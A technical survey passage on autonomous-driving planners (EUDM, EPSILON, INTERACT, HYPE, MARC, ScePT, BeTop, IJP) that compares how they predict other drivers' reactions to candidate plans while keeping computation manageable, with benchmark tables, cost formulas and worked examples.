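Even with only seven ego sequences, six nearby drivers with three possible intentions each would require 7 × 3⁶ = 5,103 rollouts. EUDM reduces the number of rollouts separately for each ego sequence.

The planner starts with the vehicles within a certain distance in the current and neighbouring lanes. If one intention is clearly the most likely for a driver, the planner assumes that intention. If the probabilities are close together, it runs a quick simulation of each possibility in which the driver does not react to anyone. If the driver poses no danger even without reacting, the planner again assumes the most likely intention. For the remaining drivers, it lists every combination of intentions, keeps up to a fixed number of the most important ones, and simulates those in full, including the drivers' reactions.

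If two of the six drivers fail the quick check, nine combinations remain and the seven sequences need at most 63 full rollouts. The quick check takes little computation because it is an independent forecast of the kind described earlier. But the planner never applies the check to a driver whose intention it wrongly treats as certain.

Zhang and colleagues compared EUDM with MPDM on two simulated tracks. They also tested a version of EUDM that kept the policy tree but did not select risky intentions.

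| Track | Planner | Time spent too close to another vehicle | Average speed | Uncomfortable braking per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double merge | MPDM | 4.8% | 4.9 m/s | 1.85 |
| Double merge | Policy tree only | 4.3% | 5.3 m/s | 2.50 |
| Double merge | EUDM | 2.5% | 4.9 m/s | 0.38 |
| Ring | MPDM | 4.2% | 13.4 m/s | 1.09 |
| Ring | Policy tree only | 3.0% | 14.4 m/s | 1.41 |
| Ring | EUDM | 0.3% | 12.9 m/s | 0.48 |

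The policy tree alone made the vehicle faster but made it brake hard more often. Most of the improvement in safety came from simulating the risky intentions, but this also removed the gain in speed. Testing more plans for the ego vehicle therefore helped mainly when combined with a better choice of which actions by other drivers to simulate.

Haggenmiller and Olson's *Monte-Carlo Policy-Tree Decision Making* also lets policies change within the horizon, but it uses random sampling to choose which policy sequences to explore instead of allowing only one change.

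### EPSILON on the road

EPSILON has one layer that chooses a sequence of actions by simulation and another that turns the result into a smooth trajectory. Each layer took less than 50 milliseconds on a desktop with an Intel i7-8700 processor. Because the layers can work at the same time on successive plans, EPSILON produces 20 plans per second, although a single plan may take up to 100 milliseconds to pass through both.

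Ding and colleagues also tested it in a real car on a busy urban expressway, without a detailed map. They drove a 12.5-kilometre route that had an entrance or exit about every 500 metres, and repeated it for a total of four drives. In the first two drives, a person requested the lane changes and the planner looked for a gap. In the other two, the planner could also start lane changes itself. The car completed 40 of the 49 lane changes: 27 of 31 in the first two drives and 13 of 18 in the other two.

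The safety driver took over seven times, six because of an unsafe lane change and once because of an unsafe distance. Three of the takeovers happened on the third drive, which ran into traffic jams and averaged 31 km/h. The car completed five of eight lane changes on that drive. Ding and colleagues attribute three of the seven takeovers to badly timed lane changes caused by noisy sensor data, two to aggressive drivers who blocked the car, one to a misjudged intention and one to sudden braking by the car ahead. They had tuned the planner to drive assertively, and note that a more cautious setting would have needed fewer interventions.

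These drives show that a planner can simulate reacting drivers fast enough for real traffic. There were too few drives to conclude much about safety, but seven takeovers in about 50 kilometres is far too many for a car without a safety driver.

### Refining a plan against one forecast

The policies in MPDM and EPSILON are hand-written rules, and the planner can choose only among the manoeuvres they produce. INTERACT, which Distelzweig and colleagues presented in September 2026, combines a small number of forecasts with a much finer search. They assume that other road users respond mainly to a plan's intent, such as merging ahead of them, and not to its exact shape. If so, a forecast made for one merging trajectory also holds for similar ones.

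The planner first generates trajectories along the ego vehicle's lane and the neighbouring lanes. It varies how soon the vehicle joins each lane, which produces both abrupt and gradual lane changes, and combines each path with five target speeds. It then selects five of these trajectories, called anchors. It picks the best-scoring trajectory first, then repeatedly adds the one farthest from those already selected, to avoid five nearly identical versions of the best manoeuvre.

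For each anchor, the planner sets the ego vehicle's future to that anchor and forecasts the other road users once with SMART, the step-by-step traffic model described earlier. It then searches for a better trajectory near the anchor while keeping that forecast fixed.

The search uses the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly draws random candidates and concentrates later draws around the best ones. A four-second plan consists of 40 pairs of acceleration and steering commands. The planner starts from the anchor's commands and draws 24 random variations of the whole sequence. It calculates the path each would produce, scores all 24 and keeps the best six. The average and spread of those six determine where it draws the next 24. After ten rounds, the planner takes the best trajectory it has found for that anchor. Finally, it compares the five refined trajectories, each scored against its own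 forecast, and follows the best one.

Let τ̄ be the anchor, τ a variation of it, and ξ(τ̄) the agents' predicted motion in response to the anchor. The search maximises

J(τ) = S(τ, ξ(τ̄)) − λ (1/T) Σ_t ‖τ_t − τ̄_t‖.

S is the driving score, which covers collisions, progress, comfort and similar criteria. The other term is a penalty on the average distance between the variation and the anchor at the same moments. With λ = 0.1, an average distance of one metre gives a penalty of 0.1, while the benchmark score on which S is modelled runs from 0 to 1. A correct evaluation would use ξ(τ), the agents' response to the variation itself. The penalty is meant to keep τ close enough to τ̄ that the agents would respond to both in nearly the same way.

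With five anchors, ten rounds and 24 variations, the planner evaluates 1,200 plans but needs only five forecasts. If the hardware can process all five anchors in parallel, this takes the roughly 236 milliseconds worked out earlier. Each forecast covers five seconds, one more than the plan, because the planner also has to check for an imminent collision at the plan's end.

Refinement evaluates 240 plans per anchor in 31.8 milliseconds, or about 0.13 milliseconds per plan. A forecast takes 172 milliseconds, roughly 1,300 times as long as evaluating one plan. Each of the ten rounds of the search depends on the results of the previous one, so the rounds cannot run in parallel. If the planner generated new forecasts in every round, the forecasts alone would take at least 1.72 seconds, even with all the variations in a round processed together.

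Removing the refinement lowered the closed-loop score by 2.9 points on Test14-hard, a set of difficult scenes, and by 5.0 points on a set of 30 lane changes. Most of the loss was in progress along the route. Removing the anchors lowered the score by more than 12 points on both sets. Using more than five anchors brought little benefit, and on Test14-hard it led to more collisions that were the ego vehicle's fault.

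### Removing the penalty

Distelzweig and colleagues tested the penalty by setting λ to zero, which lets the search move any distance from the anchor. On Test14-hard, the ego vehicle made 4.0 points more progress, but its time-to-collision compliance (the share of scenes in which it always stays at least a set time away from a collision) fell by 6.3 points. On the lane-change set, compliance fell by 6.7 points. Raising λ to 0.5 kept the vehicle so close to the anchors that it lost 2.5 points of progress on Test14-hard, without becoming any safer.

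The search may be exploiting outdated forecasts, which would explain the fall in compliance. For example, a driver might slow down for the anchor's gentle merge, and the search could then replace it with a faster merge that relies on the same reaction. But the penalty could also help because the anchors are smooth trajectories that follow a lane, and staying close to them may be safer even if the forecast is equally accurate everywhere. Separating the two explanations would require predicting the agents' reactions again for the refined plans and measuring how much those reactions changed, which Distelzweig and colleagues do not report.

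The lane-change result also comes from only 30 scenes, so the 6.7-point difference amounts to two scenes. The result on Test14-hard is stronger because the 6.3-point difference there amounts to about 17 scenes.

### Learned proposals in HYPE

HYPE, Yu and colleagues' occupancy-grid planner, applies the same idea to trajectories from a neural network. The network proposes three trajectories, each three seconds long, that suit the route and the traffic, and the planner makes one forecast for each. It then tries to improve on each proposal by exploring nearby alternatives with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible actions and spends most of its time on the branches that have scored well so far.

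The search changes the proposal's acceleration by up to 0.5 m/s² and its steering angle by up to 0.1 radians. A point in the search tree visited v times can have at most 2√v branches, so 100 visits allow 20. The planner runs 200 iterations per proposal, or 600 iterations for three forecasts. Its cost function penalises only the risk of collision and straying from the proposal, and the second penalty acts much like INTERACT's. Yu and colleagues rely on the network that generates the proposals for everything else that makes a good manoeuvre.

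They measured how the number of proposals affected runtime and driving in 200 scenes with reactive traffic.

| Proposals | Prediction | Search | Total time | Closed-loop score | Scenes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 229 ms | 85 ms | 315 ms | 88.8 | 3 |
| 2 | 238 ms | 261 ms | 499 ms | 89.9 | 2 |
| 3 | 265 ms | 396 ms | 661 ms | 91.3 | 1 |
| 6 | – | – | – | 91.3 | 1 |

The prediction times include generating the proposals and drawing the scene on the grid. Going from one proposal to three adds 36 milliseconds to prediction but 311 to the search. Reducing HYPE's forecasts below three would therefore save little time. In INTERACT, by contrast, prediction takes nearly three quarters of the runtime. HYPE takes 661 milliseconds in total, which is too slow to produce a new plan even twice a second, though Yu and colleagues expect faster graphics code to remove most of the 136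 milliseconds spent on drawing.

As with INTERACT, a few proposals gave most of the benefit. Three and six proposals gave almost the same result, although the differences in collisions are too small to conclude much from.

### When a small change alters another driver's decision

EPSILON relies on a similar assumption, though less obviously. During a rollout, the agents react to the ego vehicle's simulated motion at every step, so the forecast fits that motion. The second layer then smooths the ego trajectory but leaves the agents' predicted motion unchanged. Like INTERACT, EPSILON has a cost term that keeps the new trajectory close to the simulated one.

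The assumption works well when reactions change gradually. Suppose the ego vehicle merges one metre further back than the anchor did. Under the IDM, the car behind brakes a little harder and settles at the same distance behind the ego vehicle, so it also ends up about a metre further back. The error in the forecast is then about as large as the change in the plan.

A driver's decision to give way can change abruptly at a threshold, such as the critical gap described earlier. Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 50 km/h, and another driver, who will reach the junction from a side road in two seconds, needs a four-second gap to join the main road. If the ego vehicle follows the anchor, the gap will be 3.9 seconds, so the forecast shows the driver waiting. If the ego vehicle instead follows a refined plan that has it brake at just 0.27 m/s² during those two seconds and then hold its speed,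 the gap will be 4.1 seconds and the driver will pull out. Over a four-second plan, the average distance from the anchor is about 0.6 metres, which adds only 0.06 to INTERACT's objective. The planner would still evaluate the slower plan as if the other driver were waiting.

Merging has similar thresholds. In one of EPSILON's simulated tests, Ding and colleagues had drivers in the next lane ignore the ego vehicle until its centre came within 2.55, 2.00 or 1.75 metres of the middle of their lane, depending on how cooperative the drivers were supposed to be. With the 1.75-metre setting, a plan that brings the ego vehicle to 1.8 metres from the middle gets no response, but one that goes ten centimetres further makes the driver behind yield.

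*MARC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows a simulated left turn in which small movements have a large effect. The ego vehicle creeps into a junction without traffic lights, and an approaching car stops for it. In another scene, the ego vehicle begins to pass a parked car but has to return to its lane because an oncoming driver appears unlikely to yield. That driver's decision could depend on how far out of its lane the ego vehicle already is when the two meet.

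INTERACT's penalty restricts timing least in slow traffic, where such negotiations are common. A half-second delay shifts the ego vehicle by 7.5 metres at 15 m/s, but by only 1 metre at 2 m/s. If the delay applies throughout the plan, the penalty is 0.75 at the higher speed and 0.1 at the lower one. INTERACT also drops the penalty for anchors that would lead to a predicted collision, so that the search can find a plan that avoids it. The refined plan may then be far from the anchor, while the other drivers in the forecast are still reacting to the anchor.

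Human drivers have different thresholds for yielding, which a learned predictor can represent by assigning probabilities to yielding and not yielding. But INTERACT samples only one future per anchor. If the driver at the junction is equally likely to wait or go, INTERACT evaluates all 240 variations of that anchor against the same randomly chosen outcome.

Frequent replanning limits the damage, because a new forecast soon reflects what the other driver is actually doing. But the planner may then switch back and forth between manoeuvres. Li and colleagues added noise to the predictions for a car that was staying in its lane, so that it sometimes seemed about to change lanes. EPSILON switched policies and braked suddenly, with accelerations and decelerations of up to 1.13 m/s², compared with 0.78 m/s² for their own planner, MARC.

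MARC plans for several responses to the same manoeuvre. Like EPSILON, it simulates each ego policy with a few combinations of the agents' intentions. It then plans a shared opening for the ego vehicle and a separate continuation for each simulated outcome. The continuations branch off as late as the outcomes allow, so the ego vehicle can wait to see whether another driver yields. Planning the branches takes an extra optimisation but no extra rollouts, and MARC still ran 20 times a second on a desktop computer.

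In 100 simulated runs, a neighbouring car cut in without regard for the ego vehicle. A planner without branches avoided a collision in 83 runs. Adding branches that separated at a fixed time raised this to 93, and making the separation time flexible raised it to 96. When the planner also gave more weight to dangerous outcomes, it avoided a collision in all 100 runs, and its hardest braking averaged 1.14 m/s², compared with 3.48 m/s² without branches.

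EPSILON uses a simpler safeguard that also needs no extra rollouts. It starts a lane change only if another policy it has already simulated, such as abandoning the lane change, would also be safe. In the simulated merge with the least cooperative drivers, removing this rule and the planner's other safety checks raised its average safety cost from 16.8 to 147.2. The backup was less reliable on the road, where it succeeded in four of the ten cases in which the car needed it.

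For INTERACT, Distelzweig and colleagues suggest adjusting the penalty to how sensitive the forecast is to changes in the ego trajectory. The search would have to stay close to the anchor near a give-way threshold but could move further away on an open road. Measuring that sensitivity would probably require extra forecasts. The planner could check more directly by predicting the reactions once more for the winning plan before driving it. At the reported speed, this would add 172 milliseconds, for a total of about 408. It would detect a changed decision at the junction, but the planner would then need a fallback plan or time to search again.

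## Letting only some agents react

A planner can also save computation by letting only a few agents react to each plan. The predictor forecasts the others once, before it considers any plan, and reuses that forecast for every plan. In the earlier example with 30 plans, 20 agents and 80 time steps, conditioning every agent on every plan takes 48,000 agent-steps. If only four agents react, they account for 30 × 4 × 80 = 9,600 agent-steps and the other 16 for 16 × 80 = 1,280, so the total falls by a factor of 4.4. The 16 do not respond to the four, but the four can still respond to them, for example by braking behind a car with a fixed trajectory.

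### Counting futures in groups

The reduction is much larger when each agent has several modes. If any of the 20 agents can affect any other, three modes per agent give the 3.5 billion joint futures counted earlier. If the agents instead form five groups of four, and agents in different groups do not affect each other, each group has 3⁴ = 81 joint futures and the five groups have 5 × 81 = 405 in total. If the ego vehicle interacts with only one group, only that group needs new forecasts for each of the 30 plans. The other four groups are forecast once, so the total is 30 × 81 + 4 × 81 = 2,754 futures.

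The total depends mostly on the size of the largest group.

| How 20 agents divide | Joint futures, with three modes per agent |
|---|---|
| 10 groups of 2 | 90 |
| 5 groups of 4 | 405 |
| 2 groups of 10 | 118,098 |
| 1 group of 20 | 3.5 billion |

Groups merge as traffic gets denser. Suppose a program puts two successive cars in the same group whenever the gap between them is under 30 metres. If the cars are randomly spaced along a long lane with an average gap of g metres, the average group contains e^(30/g) cars. The average is 1.6 cars when g is 60, 2.7 when g is 30, 7.4 when g is 15 and 20 when g is 10. Halving the average gap squares the average group size, and the number of joint futures grows exponentially with group size. Grouping therefore saves the least computation in dense traffic, where a planner most needs to predict reactions.

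### How ScePT forms groups

Chen and colleagues built their predictor ScePT around groups of this kind. The program first moves every agent forward at constant velocity and finds the smallest distance between each pair at any moment up to the horizon:

dᵢⱼ = min_t ‖xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)‖.

If this distance is below a threshold d₀, which depends on the types of road user, the program links the two agents with a weight of d₀/dᵢⱼ. Two cars on different roads may be 50 metres apart now but still get a strong link because they would reach the junction at the same time. The program then divides the network into groups of limited size with the Louvain algorithm, a fast approximate method for finding clusters. It removes the links between groups, so an agent can influence any other agent in its own group but none outside it.

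A neural network next scores each agent's possible modes and how well each pair of modes fits together. If zᵢ is the mode of agent i, the probability of a joint mode follows from the sum of these scores:

log P(z₁, …, z_n) = Σᵢ fᵢ(zᵢ) + Σᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) + constant.

To find the constant, the program must sum over every combination of modes in the group. In the pedestrian tests, each person had six modes and each group had at most five people, so there were up to 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations. A group of ten would have had more than 60 million.

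Chen and colleagues measured how the size limit affected accuracy on recorded city driving. The table gives the error in predicted position, in metres.

| Largest group allowed | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | After 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 1.63 | 2.68 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.93 | 1.63 | 2.58 |
| 6 | 0.64 | 1.27 | 1.90 | 2.90 |

A limit of six agents per group gave the worst forecasts throughout, even though larger groups capture more interactions. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the number of combinations, which makes it hard to select a few good ones. A limit of four gave better forecasts than a limit of two only at four seconds, perhaps because reactions take that long to change a car's position noticeably. Using the agents' current distances instead of their predicted closest distances raised the four-second error from 2.58 to 2.71 metres.

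The size limit keeps the computation manageable in dense traffic, but the program then leaves out real interactions between groups. Chen and colleagues suggest that this explains ScePT's relatively large final-position errors on crowded pedestrian recordings. This is probably only part of the explanation, because ScePT's error was also more than twice that of an older predictor, Trajectron++, on one recording from a less crowded set (1.12 metres against 0.46).

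ScePT's unoptimised code took up to 240 milliseconds on a CPU to predict three joint modes without conditioning on a plan. At that speed, thirty forecasts run one after another could take about seven seconds, so grouping alone does not make it practical to predict again for every plan.

### Measuring how far a forecast shifts

Distance is only a rough guide to who will react. *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* (2025) points out that agents can be close together without interacting. For example, two cars may drive side by side in neighbouring lanes without affecting each other. But the driver on a side road described earlier reacts to an ego vehicle 83 metres away when deciding whether to pull out.

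A more direct method is to measure how much an agent's forecast changes once the predictor knows the ego vehicle's plan. The interactivity score does this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For plan τ and agent i, it is

Iᵢ(τ) = D_KL(p(ξᵢ | τ) ‖ p(ξᵢ)) = Σ p(ξᵢ | τ) log [p(ξᵢ | τ) / p(ξᵢ)],

where the sum runs over the agent's possible trajectories ξᵢ. Suppose a driver has a 30 per cent chance of slowing down in the unconditioned forecast and a 90 per cent chance if the ego vehicle merges. With natural logarithms, the score is 0.79. If the merge raises another driver's chance of slowing down from 30 to only 35 per cent, the score is 0.006, and the planner can probably leave that driver's forecast fixed.

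*Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (2023) uses a simpler version that compares forecasts with and without the ego vehicle. It assumes that both are normal distributions with the same fixed spread σ. The divergence then equals the squared distance between the two average trajectories, divided by 2σ². A shift of 2 metres gives a score of 2 if σ is 1 metre, but 50 if σ is 0.2 metres. A cut-off that works for one predictor may therefore be useless for another with a smaller σ.

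*Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied the KL score to pairs of agents in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic. The score exceeded 10 for 73 per cent of pairs in a set chosen for its interactions and for 48 per cent in the standard set. It clearly distinguished the two sets, but a planner using a cut-off of 10 would still treat almost half the pairs in the standard set as interacting.

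The score also requires the ego-conditioned forecasts that this method is meant to avoid. The planner can reduce that work by calculating the score for only one representative plan per manoeuvre. With three manoeuvres, the conditioned forecasts for all 20 agents take 4,800 agent-steps, and the unconditioned forecast takes 1,600. Simulating four reacting agents for all 30 plans adds 9,600. The total is 16,000 agent-steps, a third of what it would take to simulate all 20 agents reacting to every plan.

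The score comes from a conditional predictor, so it can also reflect hindsight rather than influence. *Interventional Behavior Prediction* argues that such predictors can overstate how much the ego vehicle affects others, and that planners should treat the plan as an intervention. In the earlier example of recorded merges, where hindsight raised the probability of room from 30 to 79 per cent, the score for the first second would be about 0.5, although the merge had not yet begun. Such an error only wastes computation if the planner lets every agent above a cut-off react, but if the planner selects a fixed number of agents, a falsely high score can exclude a driver who would react.

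Some researchers remove one agent from the scene and check whether another behaves differently, which avoids conditioning on a plan. This measures the effect of the removed agent's presence, but a planner needs to know how the other agent's behavior would differ between candidate plans. A driver following the ego vehicle would speed up if the ego vehicle were removed, but might behave identically under every candidate plan that keeps the same speed.

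### Predicting whose paths cross

*Reasoning Multi-Agent Behavioral Topology for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) selects agents by predicting whose paths will cross. Its method, BeTop, borrows from braid theory, the mathematics of intertwined strands. For agents i and j, BeTop expresses both future trajectories in coordinates aligned with agent i's heading and keeps only the sideways positions. Plotted against time, these positions form two strands, and the relation eᵢⱼ is 1 if the strands cross and 0 otherwise. A car that drives across the ego vehicle's path from the right creates a crossing, while one that stays in the neighbouring lane does not. BeTop trains a network on recorded trajectories to estimate the probability of each crossing from the current scene.

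The method ignores how far apart two agents are along the road. Two cars in the same lane have nearly the same sideways position, so tiny sideways movements could determine whether their strands cross, even though the car behind reacts to the one ahead.

Liu and colleagues compared crossings in recorded trajectories with human labels of which agents were interacting. The crossings matched 96.7 per cent of the labels, compared with 83.3 per cent for a rule that always picked the six nearest agents. High agreement is easy when most pairs do not interact, so a better test is how well a method ranks interacting pairs above the others (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). BeTop's crossings scored 0.731 on this test and the nearest-agent rule 0.702, which suggests that the crossings mainly helped to reject irrelevant agents. These figures used the true future trajectories, and a planner that has to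 predict the crossings would probably do worse.

Checking every pair among N agents takes on the order of N² operations. If the planner needs only the relations of N_I agents of interest, this falls to N_I × N. With 32 agents, four of them of interest, the planner checks 128 relations instead of 1,024.

During training, BeTop's planner also uses the crossings to limit the number of joint futures. It selects the four agents most likely to cross the ego vehicle's path, each with six predicted trajectories, and finds the six most probable of their 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations in 1.6 milliseconds. With 32 agents, there would be about 8 × 10²⁴ combinations. The planner multiplies the agents' separate probabilities to get each combination's probability, so a highly ranked combination can still contain trajectories that conflict. The other agents still count towards a separate penalty, based on the worst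 predicted outcome, for the opening part of the plan.

Measured times show how much using fewer agents can save. Liu and colleagues compared their network with MTR, an earlier predictor.

| Agents forecast | BeTop's network | MTR |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 89 ms | 84 ms |
| 16 | 120 ms | 123 ms |
| 32 | 166 ms | 193 ms |

Cutting the number of agents from 32 to 8 reduced the running time of BeTop's network by less than half, presumably because the hardware processes many agents in parallel. Selecting a quarter of the agents is therefore unlikely to make a planner four times as fast. Memory use fell by two thirds, from 19.2 to 6.5 gigabytes.

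An agent can still be useful as input when its reactions are not simulated. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues varied how many other agents the network took as input when forecasting each agent. Accuracy was highest with 32 and fell slightly with more. Processing the past motion of 32 neighbours takes far less computation than simulating their reactions to every plan.

### Ranking agents with a formula

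Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, use a simple formula to decide which cars react in a simulator for testing planners. For each agent i, they calculate an interaction intensity

Sᵢ = w_d exp(−dᵢ/D) + w_v |vᵢ|/v_max + w_h (1 − |cos Δθᵢ|).

Here dᵢ is the agent's distance from the ego vehicle, D a distance scale, vᵢ its velocity relative to the ego vehicle, v_max the highest relative speed in the scene and Δθᵢ the difference in heading. The three weights w determine how much each term counts. A neural network generates the motion of the k agents with the highest scores, which lets them react, while the rest repeat their recorded trajectories. A planner on the road has no recording of the future, so it would use a fixed forecast for the remaining agents. The planner in *Interactive Joint Planning* makes a similar split, with six reacting agents and ten fixed ones.

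The formula needs only one short calculation per agent, but it can rank agents badly. Suppose all the weights are 1 and D is 30 metres. A car 10 metres behind in the next lane, driving at the same speed as the ego vehicle, scores 0.72, all of it from the distance term. A car 60 metres away that has already crossed the junction and is driving away at a right angle can score 2.1, because the score doesn't depend on whether two cars are approaching or moving apart. If k is small, the departing car could react while the car behind, which matters most for a merge, keeps a fixed prediction.

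In Peng and colleagues' tests, the ego vehicle collided with another car in 1.45 per cent of cases, compared with 1.75 per cent for Nexus, the simulation model theirs builds on. They credit the lower rate to both the selection of agents and a step that smooths the trajectories, so the result does not show how much the selection contributed. Repeating recorded trajectories also makes the traffic more realistic almost by definition.

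A fixed k gives a predictable running time, which is valuable in a vehicle that has to replan several times a second, but extra agents in dense traffic make the forecast worse. With a cut-off, they make it slower instead, because the number of reacting agents rises with density.

### The theory of nearly independent agents

A similar problem arises in teams of robots that only sometimes get in each other's way. Street, Mansouri and Lacerda (2023) review models that take advantage of the fact that the robots interact only some of the time. In one family of models, each robot has its own decision process, and a small joint process covers the places where robots meet, such as a doorway. If two robots move among 100 positions each, a full joint model has 100 × 100 = 10,000 states. If they interact only when both are in the same area of ten positions, two separate models and one small joint model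 need 100 + 100 + 10 × 10 = 300 states.

This works only if interactions stay within a small, fixed part of the environment. Otherwise, as Street and colleagues note, the model becomes equivalent to the full joint model. A junction or the end of a slip road is small and fixed, like a doorway, but cars can follow one another anywhere on the road, and the place where they interact moves with them.

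Agents may also interact for only part of the planning period. *Solving Transition-Independent Multi-agent MDPs with Sparse Interactions (Extended version)* (Scharpff, Roijers et al., 2015) describes a program that plans road maintenance by several contractors, who pay a penalty if their simultaneous work disrupts traffic. Once a contractor has finished every task that could clash with the others' work, the program plans the rest of that contractor's work separately, without making the overall plan any worse. A driving planner could similarly stop simulating the reactions of a car that has turned off the road. However, the contractors affect only each other's costs, while cars also affect each other's motion, so the planner would have to be sure that the departing car could no longer influence any road user relevant to the driving plan.

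In *Scalable Planning in Multi-Agent MDPs*, Sahabandu, Niu and colleagues (2021) analyse agents that only slightly affect each other's motion. They call a system δ-transition dependent if, with an agent's own state and action fixed, changing the other agents' states and actions alters the probability of any outcome for that agent by at most δ. If δ = 0, the system has the factorised transition described earlier. They prove that, for m agents, a suitable factorised model has an error of at most mδ in the single-step probability of any joint outcome.

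These errors can add up over several steps. After t steps, the error in the probability of any event is at most tmδ, a bound that tells us nothing once it reaches 1. With 20 agents and δ = 0.001, this happens after 50 steps, or five seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds. For the bound to guarantee an error below 10 percentage points over eight seconds, δ would have to be below about 0.00006.

In ordinary traffic, δ is far above that limit. The definition takes the worst case, which includes a car pulling out directly in front of another. It also ignores how far a car moves. In the earlier IDM merge, the car behind ended the first step 5 centimetres from its old forecast. In a simulation without randomness, that shift makes δ equal to 1, because the old outcome was certain and is now impossible. If the car's position were uncertain by about half a metre, the same shift would give a δ of about 0.04,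 which is still far too large for a useful guarantee.

Sahabandu and colleagues also prove a bound that does not grow with time. For any fixed policy, the factorised model's average reward over an unlimited period differs from the true value by at most

2λmδ (R_max − R_min),

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards. The number λ measures how strongly small changes in the transitions can alter the system's long-run behaviour. If λ = 1 and there are 20 agents, a δ of 0.025 makes the bound as large as the whole range of rewards. A long-run average is also a poor measure for a driving planner, which has to avoid a collision in the next few seconds.

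Approximate independence can work much better than the theory guarantees. Sahabandu and colleagues tested a method that improves one agent's policy at a time while keeping the others fixed. Their proof guarantees only about half the best possible reward, even when δ = 0. In simulated patrols with two or three units, the method achieved more than 99 per cent of the best possible reward and took 8 to 31 per cent as long as an exact solution. These problems had at most eight locations and were tiny compared with a traffic scene.

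### When the planner leaves out the wrong agent

An agent can be irrelevant under one plan and important under another. Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 15 m/s, and a car 30 metres behind in the left lane is doing 20 m/s. If the ego vehicle stays in its lane, the other car passes without reacting, so its relevance score for that plan would be close to zero. The planner therefore keeps the car's forecast fixed, then considers moving left after two seconds, when the car is 20 metres behind. In the fixed forecast, the car keeps its speed and hits the ego vehicle four seconds later. A real driver could brake at just 1.25 m/s² and match the ego vehicle's speed while still 10 metres behind it. The planner rejects a reasonable lane change because it chose which agents could react based on a different plan.

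An agent can also affect the ego vehicle's plan indirectly, through its effect on another agent. In the merge with no gap, the car that the ego vehicle merges in front of slows from 5 to 4 m/s to let it in. If another car is 2 metres behind that car and has a fixed forecast, the two collide in the simulation after two seconds. A planner that checks only for collisions with the ego vehicle would miss this collision. A predictor that takes the rear car into account, but treats it as unable to react, might instead forecast that the car ahead of it will not slow down.

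Chen and colleagues show a longer chain of reactions. When they made one car accelerate at 4 m/s², ScePT predicted that a second car would swerve to avoid it, which then affected a third car and two pedestrians. All five had to be in the same group for the forecast to include these effects. With a limit of four per group, which worked best in their accuracy tests, the forecast would have missed at least one road user's part in the chain.

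To reduce such errors, a planner could choose the reacting agents separately for each manoeuvre. If it selects four agents for each of three manoeuvres, still only four agents react under each plan. But the planner is then comparing plans under different assumptions, and one manoeuvre may look safer than another only because more of the relevant drivers are allowed to make room. Letting every selected agent react under every plan makes the comparison fairer. However, if the three selections do not overlap, 12 of the 20 agents react, and the saving in agent-steps falls from a factor of 4.4 to 1.6.

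The planner could also check each forecast for conflicts. If a reacting agent's new trajectory comes too close to a fixed agent's, the planner would let the fixed agent react as well and repeat the simulation. This check would rarely add agents on an open road. In the slow queue described earlier, where a merge disturbs about five cars within eight seconds, it could add one car after another and require a new simulation each time.

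## Computing reactions by joint optimisation or as a game

A planner can also run its predictor once, without any candidate plan, and then calculate how other road users would depart from that forecast to make room for the planner's vehicle. The predictor's running time then doesn't depend on the number of plans, but calculating the reactions also takes time and requires an assumption about how much other drivers mind giving way.

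### Optimising the other drivers' trajectories

Interactive Joint Planning (IJP), which Chen and colleagues presented in 2023, plans for nearby agents as if it could steer them, but with a penalty for moving them away from their forecasts. It first runs the predictor AgentFormer without an ego plan, which gives four possible futures of the whole scene over three seconds, and samples a set of trajectories for the ego vehicle. From these futures and trajectories it picks up to six starting points, and from each one it optimises the trajectories of the ego vehicle and six nearby agents together. Ten more agents keep their forecasts and are treated as moving obstacles.

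The optimisation minimises

η_e [J_ref(x_e, x_ref) + J_u(u_e)] + η_o [J_dev(x_o, x_pred) + J_u(u_o)].

Here x is a trajectory and u is the acceleration and steering that produce it, with the subscript e for the ego vehicle and o for the other agents. J_ref penalises the ego vehicle for deviating from its desired trajectory x_ref, J_dev penalises moving the other agents off their forecast x_pred, and J_u penalises hard or abrupt acceleration. The trajectories must respect physical limits, avoid collisions and stay within the lanes, but the program can relax the last two requirements if no solution exists otherwise.

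The agents' optimised trajectories then serve as the ego-conditioned forecast. In one simulated scene, the ego vehicle changed lanes and the optimiser moved the car behind it one lane to the right, although the predictor had never received the ego vehicle's plan.

The weights η_e and η_o determine how far the ego vehicle expects others to yield. Suppose a merge needs 4 metres more room than the forecast leaves. The ego vehicle can provide x metres by changing its own plan, and the driver behind can provide y metres by dropping back, so x + y = 4. If each displacement costs its square, the planner minimises η_e x² + η_o y², and the driver behind has to provide

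y = 4η_e / (η_e + η_o).

With equal weights, each vehicle provides 2 metres. If η_e is three times η_o, the other vehicle is predicted to provide 3 metres and the ego vehicle 1. Chen and colleagues call a planner with a large η_e selfish and one with a small η_e altruistic. They tuned both weights by hand, so the predicted yielding depends partly on a setting that nobody has measured in real drivers.

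### Distinct ways of passing

The optimiser improves trajectories through small changes. It cannot turn a plan to merge ahead of a car into one to merge behind it, because the trajectories in between would hit the car. IJP therefore starts a separate optimisation for each distinct way of passing the agents.

Mathematicians describe such alternatives as homotopy classes. Two trajectories with the same start and end belong to the same class if one can be bent continuously into the other without touching an obstacle. Driving plans usually end in different places, so Chen and colleagues extend the idea with a measure that does not need a common end point. If θ_t is the direction from an agent to the ego vehicle at step t, the total angle swept is

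Δθ = Σ_t (θ_{t+1} − θ_t).

Suppose the ego vehicle is on a slip road, directly to the right of a car in the target lane. Merging ahead of that car rotates the direction from the car to the ego vehicle 90 degrees anticlockwise, from right to straight ahead, and merging behind rotates it 90 degrees clockwise. The direction hardly changes if the two cars stay side by side. IJP uses a threshold on the angle of rotation to label every trajectory as clockwise, anticlockwise or stationary with respect to each agent. Chen and colleagues prove that any two trajectories with the same list of labels can be bent into each other while keeping those labels, so one starting point per list is enough.

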